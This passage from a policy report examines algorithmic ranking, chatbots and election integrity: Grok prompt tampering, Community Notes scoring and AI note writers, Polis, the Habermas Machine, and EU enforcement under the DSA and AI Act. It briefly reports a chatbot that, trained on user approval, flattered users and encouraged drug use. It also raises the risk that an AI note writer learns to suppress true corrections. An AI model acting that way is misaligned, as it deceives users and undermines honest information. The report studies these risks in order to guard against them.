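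The comparison suggests why Storm-1516 needed popular accounts. Platforms that only delete automated accounts will miss the popular ones that bring in the audience. They could delay recommending a new accusation against a candidate until someone has checked it, though this would also slow true stories. Government warnings might also help, but DiMolfetta (2026) found in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that federal cooperation with states and companies had weakened before the vote.

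Campaigns were also trying to influence chatbots. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) describes CampSight, a tool from the left-wing group Run for Something that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them. A conservative group has published research on which sources the models cite. A candidate who describes their policies accurately on a clear web page is doing ordinary campaigning, but creating dozens of sites falsely presented as independent is closer to capture. American officials feared that foreign governments would do this, but Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reports no confirmed case.

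### Safeguards against insiders

Moderation aimed at outsiders does not stop an owner or employee from editing the system directly. The proposed safeguards make such edits visible or prevent anyone from making them alone.

Publishing a chatbot's instructions is the easiest safeguard, and it lets outsiders restore an old version and compare its answers with the new ones, as the New York Times did. After the May incident, xAI promised to put Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. But Willison noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that a sentence xAI blamed for the July failure did not appear in the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use. Even a complete record of prompts would miss changes made through training. In June 2025, Musk asked X users for "politically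 incorrect" facts to train Grok on, and some of the replies were false.

A change log covers more because it records when and why each edit to a ranking weight, filter or instruction was made, and who requested and approved it. With such a log, an investigator could have checked what X changed around 13 July 2024. Investigators could not use the public code for this because X had not updated it since July 2023, as Pixel Envy pointed out. A company could still omit an embarrassing entry. To make that harder, an outside body could receive a digital fingerprint of each version as it goes live. The fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file later.

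Separation of duties means that the person who writes a change cannot approve and deploy it. If xAI's explanations are true, this would have stopped the February and May changes. After the May change, the company promised that employees could no longer edit the prompt without review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Less than two months later, old instructions returned through an update to other code, so a review has to cover the prompt and everything that can alter it.

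Review by colleagues is also weak protection against the owner. Platformer reports that Musk had fired an engineer who told him public interest in him was declining, and that his deputies threatened the remaining engineers with dismissal before the boost of February 2023. Few people in that position would refuse to approve a change. Someone the owner cannot dismiss, such as an outside auditor with access to the live system, would be more likely to object. Owners have little reason to accept such a reviewer unless a law or a large customer requires it.

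Outside access can reveal interference even when nobody inside the company objects to it. If X ran a random control group like the one Twitter had in 2020 and let researchers see the totals, they would see a boost like that of February 2023 within days and could compare its date with the change log. Researchers don't need a company's permission to test its chatbot. Anyone with a modest budget can ask Grok the same few dozen political questions every morning, and someone doing so in July 2025 would have seen its answers change before the company explained anything.

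## Community Notes and tools for public deliberation

X lets its users decide whether a correction appears beneath a post. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This is bridging-based ranking with real people's ratings. People use consultation tools such as Polis to look for the same kind of agreement on public policy.

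Twitter began the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pilot displayed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings, and that contributors tended to approve notes from their own side. Twitter then adopted a bridging formula. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, the company uses notes instead of relying on outside fact-checkers.

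### How a note passes

The software predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The rater intercept is high for people who approve of most notes. The rater factor is a person's position on a scale that the software works out from past ratings, without data on anyone's party. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) says this scale typically matches political orientation. The note factor measures how much more people at one end of the scale like the note than people at the other. The note intercept is the support that remains after accounting for generous raters and shared viewpoints.

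The software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, while penalising large values. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so the model explains support by viewpoint where it can. Under the thresholds set in *Birdwatch* (2022), a note passes with an intercept of at least 0.40, fails with −0.08 or less, and otherwise needs more ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still uses the same thresholds. According to X's current documentation, quoted in *Two Fault Lines* (2026), the company keeps viewpoints on a single scale "to avoid overfitting", meaning mistaking chance patterns for real ones, and expects to add dimensions as the data grow.

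Suppose the overall mean is 0.2 and every rater has an intercept of 0. Raters on the left have a factor of −1 and those on the right have a factor of +1.

| Ratings | Note intercept | Note factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on the right approves, one on the left objects | 0.26 | 0.49 | Not shown |
| One on each side approves | 0.70 | 0 | Shown |
| Nine on the right approve, one on the left objects | 0.24 | 0.53 | Not shown |

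The average rating in the first row is 0.5, which is 0.3 above the overall mean, and the penalty reduces this to an intercept of 0.3 / 1.15 = 0.26. In the second row the average is 0.8 above the mean, so the intercept is 0.8 / 1.15 = 0.70. In the third row 90% of raters approve, but the model attributes most of this approval to viewpoint.

In practice a note needs about ten ratings to pass. The formula alone could pass a note supported by only one side, if those supporters were close to the middle. For example, if every rater had a factor of 0.3 and approved the note, the intercept would be 0.50. X blocks such notes by separately requiring at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale.

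The formula makes it hard for one party to get its own notes approved, but it also lets either side block a note. If the left-wing rater in the second row changed her mind, the intercept would fall from 0.70 to 0.26 and the note would fail, even if it were true.

### Accuracy, reach and speed

Community Notes about COVID-19 and vaccines seem to be accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite an outside study that found 97% of the notes it examined on these subjects entirely accurate. But Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 American election never reached users.

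X shows few of the notes that users propose. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that X had shown only 10.0% of 437,396 notes by mid-2024. In the three days before the 2024 American election, fewer than 6% of about 15,000 notes reached helpful status, according to Poynter (2024). Some notes deserve to stay hidden, and others only argue that a post needs no note, so it is more informative to count posts. Mohammadi and colleagues report that for 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, none passed.

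Notes can also disappear after being displayed. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of displayed notes later lost their status, so only about 7% of all notes appeared and stayed. Ratings surged after X displayed a note, and people tended to rate it up if they usually agreed with its writer and down if they usually disagreed. Notes were more likely to disappear from political and health posts, and from posts by influential users and by left-leaning authors. The disappearances might reflect partisan backlash against good notes, but early raters may also have been too generous.

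Delay limits the effect further. A note takes an average of 15 hours to appear, by which time the post has typically reached 80% of its audience, according to research that Mohammadi and colleagues review. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that health posts waited a median of 10.4 hours for anyone to write a note, and that the vote took another 7.2 hours. After criticism of the delays, X announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

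*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) shows how much delay weakens the effect of notes. Once a note was attached, a post got 45.7% fewer reposts than it otherwise would have, but the reduction over the post's whole life was only 11.4%. The ratio of these figures suggests that about three-quarters of the sharing happened before the note appeared. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) compared changes in reposts between posts with and without a displayed note. According to Miller and colleagues, it estimated a larger reduction of 62%.

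Research reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues found that displaying a note increased anger in replies by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0%, particularly under political posts. Some of that anger may be aimed at the person who posted the falsehood, which is not necessarily bad.

It is also unclear whether the programme has a partisan skew. Chuai and colleagues report that contributors write notes more often on Republicans' posts, while ordinary users disproportionately request notes on Democrats' posts. Without an independent count of misleading posts from each party, neither pattern shows which group is biased.

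### AI note writers

A language model can draft a note within minutes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and AI write notes but only people rate them. X announced this arrangement on 1 July 2025 (The Week, *A new era for fact checking on social media*, 2025) and admitted the first AI writer that September.

Anyone can build a writer, but it must first submit 50 test notes. X checks that the links in these notes work, that the notes are not abusive and that they address the post's claims without adding opinions. After that, the number of notes the writer may publish depends on its "hit rate", which is the number of its notes that raters found helpful minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by its total number of notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

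X's own Community Notes team built the largest AI writer, the Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that passed, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60% of the time. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the daily number of helpful notes from all writers rose by 86%. These figures come from Miller and colleagues, who built the system, and other changes to the programme may have contributed to the rise. Still, 42% of posts with a helpful note had no human-written note, so the AI is probably reaching posts that volunteers would have missed.

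An independent field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), had more mixed results. Raters found fewer of its AI writer's notes helpful (13.07%, compared with 18.02% of human notes), but they also rejected fewer (1.12%, compared with 4.13%). The AI submitted its notes later, so they received fewer ratings, which probably explains part of both differences.

The Community Writer learns from past ratings what people are likely to approve. It discards drafts that another model predicts will fail and can withdraw a note after as few as three ratings. Training on approval led the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment to flatter its users, but flattery is less likely to work here because a note needs approval from people with opposing views. The greater risk is that the Community Writer learns to avoid true corrections that one side would reject. Miller and colleagues have published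 the system's code, so outsiders could check whether it discards more drafts on divisive subjects.

The arrangement also gives X's owner a new kind of influence. A version of Grok, the chatbot whose political instructions xAI rewrote in 2025, now drafts about half the notes that readers see. X says on its help page that notes do not represent its viewpoint and that its teams cannot edit them, but the company could still change what the model treats as misleading. Volunteers could then vote down slanted notes, but they would have to notice if the model had stopped writing certain notes and write those themselves.

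### How Polis finds shared statements

People use Community Notes to judge corrections and Polis to say what they want. On Polis, an organiser, such as a city council, poses a question, and participants write short replies and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's.

The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which the votes differ most, to place people on a map. People who vote alike end up close together. The software then tries dividing people into two, three, four and five groups based on their positions on the map, and keeps the division that separates the groups best (*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, 2025).

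Polis then looks for what its developers call group-informed consensus. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) defines this as a high estimated chance of approval both inside and outside any given group. In a hypothetical consultation on electric scooters, 1,000 participants fall into three groups.

| Statement | Group A (600 people) | Group B (300) | Group C (100) | Everyone |
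|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban scooters from the centre | 90% | 85% | 10% | 80.5% |
| Slow scooters down near schools | 70% | 75% | 70% | 71.5% |

The ban would win a simple vote, but Polis would favour the speed limit because every group supports it. The ban's supporters might fairly object that four-fifths of participants agreed with them. Polis identifies common ground, which is useful before a negotiation, but it doesn't settle whether a majority should get its way.

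Polis has long been used for public deliberation. The Taiwanese civic project vTaiwan used it in a deliberation on AI regulation, where it found five opinion groups. Moderators then invited people from different groups to explain their reasoning in a discussion. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) examines 119 Polis conversations and lists related platforms, including one in Brazil and a Japanese version from 2026. The three in the title are the developer, the organiser and the participants, who all shape the result.

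### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only select statements that people have already written. A team led by Michael Henry Tessler at Google DeepMind built a system, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that writes new ones. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), published in *Science*, reports a trial of the system.

Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a social or political question. The AI uses these opinions to draft statements that the whole group might endorse. Members criticise the draft, and the AI revises it. The researchers trained the system in several rounds on data from people to maximise the group's approval. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, and reward modelling, in which it learns to predict people's ratings.

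The experiments involved 5,734 people. The system had much the same target as the chatbots in earlier sections that learned to please their users, but it had to please several people who disagreed and who could all read and criticise the same text.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after the AI's mediation. Tessler and colleagues found no such change when people only shared their opinions with one another, so the AI's statements themselves seem to have helped reduce the division.

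This convergence is harder to judge than the preference for the AI's writing. Members may have moved closer because they understood one another better, or because they went along with a fluent text that presented one position as the group's view. Convergence alone doesn't show which happened. Researchers could test this by giving some groups a statement that slightly misreports their opinions and seeing whether members object or move towards it.

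Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in a deliberation. The trial showed that a machine's draft can be good, but on this view, people who work out a compromise face to face gain something they would not get from approving one. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that there has been relatively little empirical work on how well language models perform such tasks, so a city using one would be relying heavily on a single research programme.

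### Coordinated raters

Organised groups have already tried to influence Community Notes. In Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes*, researchers describe a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had reached helpful status in about three hours and lost it after about a day. The researchers found at least twenty other appeals like this by the same channel and one other. Nearly a third of displayed notes lose their status anyway, so the timing does not prove the appeal worked. But the tactic suits a system in which either side can block a note.

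Getting a bad note displayed is harder, because the note needs support from people who normally disagree with each other. In simulations using historical data, Selvam and colleagues found that a small coordinated group could sometimes fake this support. They tested only the core formula and changed nothing on the live site. Several of them work for xAI on Community Notes, and X introduced a defence before they published.

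That defence compares a note's overall score with its score among contributors whom X asked to rate it. If the two differ too much, X does not show the note as helpful. A group attacking a note can't choose whom X asks. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. One remaining weakness, which Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) criticise in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, is that the model gives careless raters as much influence as careful ones once it has accounted for viewpoint.

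X publishes the Community Notes code and, after 48 hours, the ratings. *Request a Note* (2025) re-ran the calculation and matched 99.7% of the notes' official statuses. Outsiders cannot run a similar check on X's feed. Publication also helps attackers plan, but hiding the data would have prevented the research that led to the new defence. Inviting people at random to rate notes is a better answer than secrecy because it still works when everyone knows the formula.

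### Who takes part

Polis offers some protection against a party branch that floods a consultation, because 300 extra members enlarge one opinion group without creating agreement in the others. But those members can still stop any statement from reaching consensus, just as one side can block a Community Note.

People who never join are a bigger problem, because the software cannot map their views. If renters do not hear about a housing consultation, owners may split into three groups and agree on a plan that renters would hate. Discussion among similar people can also move their views further from everyone else's. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes an event in Colorado where liberals moved left and conservatives moved right after each group talked among themselves.

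That paper explores using a language model to raise the missing perspectives. This may prompt a room of homeowners to consider renters, but the model's version of a renter could be a stereotype, and nobody elected the model to represent renters. Inviting a random sample of residents and paying them to attend is slower but more convincing. An organiser who can't afford that should at least publish the participants' demographics alongside the population's. Tessler and colleagues likewise warn that AI-assisted deliberation needs steps to ensure that its participants are representative.

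### Empty agreement and lost minorities

Any system that rewards broad approval risks selecting statements that nobody would dispute. In the scooter consultation, "Streets should be safe" would win broad approval but give the council no guidance. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) raises this problem with opinions that everyone takes for granted, and proposes considering how much an issue matters to the debate. Organisers could ask participants to mark the statements they consider most important, or require each statement to propose a specific action with a cost.

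Small minorities can be overlooked earlier in the process. Because Polis sorts people into at most five groups, 20 wheelchair users among 1,000 participants are unlikely to get a group of their own. If they vote like Group A on most things, their objection to scooters parked on pavements will barely change that group's average. A report that lists only shared statements would leave the objection out. An organiser can reduce this risk by publishing strong minority objections alongside the consensus, including those from people who have no group of their own on the map.

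Tessler and colleagues found that the Habermas Machine gave dissenting voices a prominent place in its statements rather than simply appealing to the majority. They measured this in their own trial, so a different model, or the same one told to keep its statements short, might not do the same.

### The organiser's choices

The organiser of a public deliberation can slant the result by how it words the question. A council that asks "How should we charge drivers to enter the city?" treats the charge as already decided. The organiser may also choose the opening statements, remove others as off-topic and decide which of a dozen shared statements to put in a press release. With an AI mediator, whoever runs the system can also change its instructions. If the organiser does any of this to favour the governing party, the tool has been captured, even if every vote is genuine and counted honestly.

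Open code and data reveal some of these choices. If a council publishes the votes, anyone can recalculate the groups and see which popular statements it left out. The council would also need to publish the statements it rejected and its reasons for rejecting them. The wording of the question needs a different safeguard, such as a small cross-party panel that must approve it before the consultation opens.

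Before the summary goes to officials, an organiser could show it to participants and ask each opinion group whether it describes their view fairly. Suppose 90% of a group of 500 accept it, 85% of a group of 400, and 40% of a group of 100. Overall approval is 83%, even though most of the smallest group think the summary misrepresents them. Publishing the lowest approval rate along with that group's corrections would give officials a reason to read beyond the summary.

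## Legal duties, risk reports and official audits in the European Union

Most of the safeguards described so far are voluntary for companies and organisers. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law, makes some of them compulsory for the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Qubit's *Addiktív algoritmusa miatt indul uniós vizsgálat a TikTokkal szemben* (2024) lists Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and TikTok among them, along with Booking.com and Wikipedia. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

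### The duties, step by step

Suppose that on a large video platform, a few thousand coordinated accounts can push a candidate's videos into many people's feeds by commenting on them early. Georgescu's promoters used a similar weakness in Romania.

Article 34 requires the platform to look for systemic risks at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public health, and people's physical and mental well-being. The platform has to consider how its recommender system contributes to each risk and whether outsiders can manipulate the service. The list does not name polarisation, although a regulator could treat it as harm to civic discourse.

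Under Article 35, the platform must reduce these risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. For example, it might give less weight to comments from new accounts. It must also consider how the measure affects people's rights, since a crude filter could hide comments from real supporters who have just joined.

Article 37 requires the platform to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. After a negative opinion, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it will not. The platform later publishes the risk assessment and the audit, but can remove confidential passages first.

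Article 38 requires platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. This option might not help against the coordinated accounts, because a feed that showed everyone the country's most discussed videos would still include the candidate's.

Article 40 gives regulators and approved researchers access to a platform's data. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests and studying systemic risks. They could check whether giving less weight to new accounts had worked. In principle, they could also ask for the results of a company's own experiments, which outsiders have rarely seen. A separate rule covers data that anyone can already view, such as public posts.

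The DSA also addresses manipulation directly. The University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) cites recital 67, a passage in the law's preamble that warns against practices that distort people's ability to make free and informed decisions. But the corresponding binding rule, Article 25, concerns interface design, such as misleading buttons, and it is less clear whether the rule also covers the order in which a feed shows posts.

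### Fines, commitments and open cases

When the Commission suspects a breach, it can issue preliminary findings, which the company may contest. The case can end with binding commitments from the company or with a decision that it broke the law, which usually brings a fine. The table combines the TikTok history in ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* with the other relevant cases.

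| Date | Platform | Subject | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | TikTok | Election interference in Romania | Proceedings opened |
| October 2025 | TikTok | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary finding |
| December 2025 | TikTok | Advertising transparency | Binding commitments |
| December 2025 | X | Transparency | Fine of €120 million |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
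| July 2026 | TikTok | Protection of minors | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | X | Plan to correct its breaches | Approved |
| November 2026 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding |

X received the first fine under the DSA, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* reports only one other, a €200 million fine that the Commission imposed on the shopping site Temu in May 2026.

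The Commission fined X for three breaches. Its paid blue checkmarks could mislead people about whose identity X had verified, its public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The decision did not concern what X's feed recommends, whether it favours a party, or the reach of Elon Musk's posts. The breach over researchers' access is still relevant to all three, because outsiders need data to investigate them. SITA's *TikTok má problémy. EÚ ho obvinila z porušenia digitálnych pravidiel* reports that the Commission's wider inquiry into X also covers illegal content and measures against disinformation.

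On 15 July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the Digital Services Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The approval does not show that X has taken the steps it proposed. A better test of compliance will be whether researchers who ask for public data now get it.

The Romanian case is the most relevant to partisan capture. Dumitrescu's *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying that the Commission had no direct interest in who won, but wanted to make sure that the result reflected citizens' choices and that no technology executive had interfered because of personal preferences. By November 2026, almost two years after opening the case, the Commission had accused TikTok of five breaches, none of them over Romania. The Romanian court had annulled the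 election within two weeks of the vote. The Commission's procedure is too slow to protect the election that prompts it, although a clear decision could change how platforms prepare for later ones.

The inquiry into Grok began because, in late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask the chatbot to undress people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of resulting images that sexualised children at 23,000 or more. The inquiry was still open when she wrote in December 2026. Its outcome could also affect political information, because it may settle whether a platform has to assess the risks of a chatbot built into its service.

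### The finding on TikTok's feed

The European Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok, issued on 6 November 2026, is the one that bears most directly on engagement ranking. The Commission objected that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the "For You" feed recommends (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). This can be harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

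Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* sets out the Commission's reasoning. If a user repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the system treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more. The Commission thinks that this repeated exposure can increase anxiety, lower self-esteem and worsen eating disorders. It concludes that TikTok's assessment of this risk does not meet the requirements of Article 34, and that its safeguards are not effective enough to satisfy Article 35.

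One of those safeguards is the "not interested" button. The Commission found that pressing it may not change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time. In an invented example of how this can happen, a feed gives a video 1 point for each predicted second of viewing, adds 10 times the chance of a like, and subtracts 20 times the chance that the user presses the button.

| Video | Expected viewing | P(like) | P("not interested") | Score | Score without viewing time |
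|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | 30 seconds | 0.10 | 0.40 | 23 | −7 |
| Cooking | 12 seconds | 0.20 | 0.05 | 13 | 1 |

The user is eight times as likely to reject the weight-loss video, but it still ranks higher because she will probably watch it for longer. Removing viewing time from the formula reverses the order.

The Commission suggests that TikTok disable viewing time as a signal, rely more on explicit preferences, make its controls easier to use and test its algorithm regularly. These changes would affect far more than weight-loss videos, because a video app can use viewing time to learn about users who never press a button. TikTok could still rank videos by engagement, because the Commission also counts likes as engagement but names only viewing time as a signal to disable. A user who likes sad videos could therefore still receive many of them.

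To reach its findings, the Commission obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Martin reports that it deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. Officials said they did not need the exact algorithm. They kept their test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. This makes sense for future investigations but prevents outsiders from checking this one, although TikTok can examine and challenge the evidence.

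Amnesty International's *France* (2025) provides some independent support. Researchers set up three TikTok accounts registered to 13-year-olds and used them to watch videos about sadness. Within 20 minutes, nearly everything in the three feeds concerned mental health, and up to half of the videos contained depressive content. Three accounts are too few to estimate how often this happens to real teenagers, but in further tests with automated accounts, watching sad videos more than doubled the share of such content that TikTok recommended. None of these tests measured whether the videos harmed anyone.

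TikTok calls the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate" in a statement to Reuters, quoted in Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*, and says they distort how its platform works. It also says it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see. TikTok does not explain in the statement why a user who presses "not interested" keeps getting similar videos. If the Commission has misread the system, TikTok could best show this by publishing how often such videos appear before and after people use the button.

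### Mental health, polarisation and the 0.2%

The European Commission's finding against TikTok is based on harm to mental health, so it does not establish that the feed polarises people. According to 24 Chasa's *Еврокомисията обвини TikTok, че алгоритъмът му действа пристрастяващо на потребителите*, POLITICO asked whether the same mechanism could contribute to radicalisation, and an official replied that the investigation had focused on mental health because the evidence there was strongest.

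The loop works the same way whatever the subject. A man who finishes videos about immigrant crime gives the system the same kind of signal as a girl who finishes videos about dieting. If TikTok stopped using viewing time, both feeds would change, but it is much less certain that the man's new feed would make him less hostile. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted tweets by what users said they wanted, attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and someone who enjoys such attacks may ask for more. Adding variety is not a reliable solution either, since Nyhan and colleagues detected no effect on attitudes when they reduced like-minded posts on Facebook.

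An official also told POLITICO that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the feed without personal recommendations, whereas 24% of the Americans in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues were already using X's chronological feed. The two groups are very different, but the difference between the feeds may also help explain the gap. TikTok's alternative isn't chronological and instead shows videos that are popular locally and around the world. Many users may find that dull, and others may not know the option exists.

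The low figure is therefore weak evidence that people are happy with profiling. But it does mean that Article 38 protects very few people on TikTok, so any real reduction in risk has to come from changes to the default feed. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. Adults would keep the present default unless the Commission confirmed its finding or platforms changed voluntarily.

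### What companies leave out of their risk reports

Because a company writes its own risk assessment, it has considerable control over what an auditor or regulator sees first. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines TikTok's 2025 report. In the report, TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing of similar videos can harm people even when each video follows its rules. But it groups this danger with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges under "Online Engagement Risks", and gives the whole category one set of ratings.

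TikTok rates the severity of these risks as medium-high and their probability as likely. It rates the risk that remains after its safeguards as medium. A single rating can hide changes in the individual risks. For instance, it might stay at medium if people spent less time on the app but their feeds became more repetitive. Isola also finds little information about what TikTok shows users after a first video, such as how often similar ones follow or whether they become more extreme.

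The evidence for the lower rating is weak too. TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, designed to avoid showing similar videos in a row when repetition could make them harmful. TikTok does not say how much repetition it allows. To support its rating, it cites removals of videos that break its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that do not break the rules, so, as Isola points out, removals cannot show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok likewise measures its user controls by how many people use them, not by whether they change the feed.

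TikTok may already have better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which revealed that the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from about 10% of its users, as a control group. Withholding a safeguard from vulnerable teenagers is hard to defend, but comparing the two groups could show how much the changes reduced repetition. A risk report should include that result.

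Vergnolle found a larger gap in X's three annual reports, none of which mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, although X had built the chatbot into its platform. In a forthcoming study of the legal and technical links between Grok and X, she concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in the reports. X also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and judged that it had the risk under control.

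The omission matters for politics because xAI repeatedly changed Grok's political instructions in 2025. If X left Grok out of its assessments altogether, it did not assess how those changes might affect civic discourse. An auditor who works from a company's own list of risks could confirm that every control on the list exists and still overlook Grok.

Risk reports that barely change from year to year are another warning sign. According to Infokava, Meta acknowledged the danger of scam advertisements in four annual reports, but neither the reports nor the company's approach changed much. Meta rejects the Commission's preliminary findings in that case and says it has removed more than 159 million scam advertisements. That figure alone doesn't show whether users were safer, which also depends on how many scam advertisements remained.

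To protect auditors' independence, the DSA bars any auditor that sold the company related services in the previous year, and it forbids fees that depend on the audit's result. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to avoid awkward questions. The Commission could reduce this problem by deciding which services every report must cover and requiring a separate rating for each serious risk. It could also require figures on outcomes. Before an election, for example, an auditor could use matched test accounts to measure how often each party's supporters see attacks on their own side, then repeat the test after the platform changes its ranking. The academic audit of TikTok in 2024 showed that this is feasible.

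### Manipulation and elections in the AI Act

The EU's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act applies to AI systems generally, including chatbots that are not part of a large platform. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if those techniques aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so.

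The rule could be hard to apply to systems like the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained to please its users. Encouraging someone to take drugs, as this one did, could clearly cause significant harm, but nobody designed the chatbot to manipulate people. A court would have to decide whether a technique that a system learns in training counts as "purposefully" manipulative.

The harm condition is a greater obstacle in politics. If a campaign's chatbot invents a scandal and persuades a voter to switch parties, it has deceived her and changed her decision, but it is hard to call a vote for a lawful party a significant harm to her. The case for harm would be stronger if the chatbot gave her the wrong polling date and she lost her vote. Much of what voters would object to as manipulation could therefore remain legal under this rule.

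The Act's high-risk category covers more political uses. It includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, but not tools that only help organise a campaign and never address voters. A chatbot like those in the experiments by Lin and colleagues would probably be high-risk if a party used it. Its developer would have to manage risks, document the system, keep records and make human oversight possible.

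These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them for this category to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will therefore not apply during the French presidential election due in April 2027.

General assistants are harder to classify because their developers can say they never intended to influence votes. A popular chatbot that sends voters to the wrong party could therefore fall outside the high-risk category, even though it might affect more people than a campaign's own tool. Feeds fall mostly under the DSA. The European Parliament wanted to class the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms as high-risk, but the final AI Act does not.

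The EU has kept adding rules, such as a ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs, which took effect in December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether vigorous enforcement of existing law would have been a better response. Her question also applies to elections, because adding another category of high-risk system would achieve little if companies could leave important products out of their reports for three years without consequences.

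### The risk of state control over speech

Cyprus Mail's *Addictive TikTok charged with breaching EU rules* (2026) reports that the US government has criticised the EU's enforcement as censorship and that the dispute has led to threats of tariffs. The objection deserves consideration even though American companies have an interest in weaker rules, because "harm to civic discourse" is a vague phrase and governments nominate the commissioners who enforce it. A platform that risks losing 6% of its turnover may hide lawful but controversial posts without an explicit order, and the public might never find out.

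Officials reply that the TikTok case is "not about removing content". They have asked the company to change how it ranks videos, and Regnier, speaking about Romania, likewise disclaimed any interest in which candidate wins. The DSA also requires platforms to assess risks to free expression, gives users a right to appeal when a platform removes or demotes their posts under its rules, and lets companies challenge fines in court.

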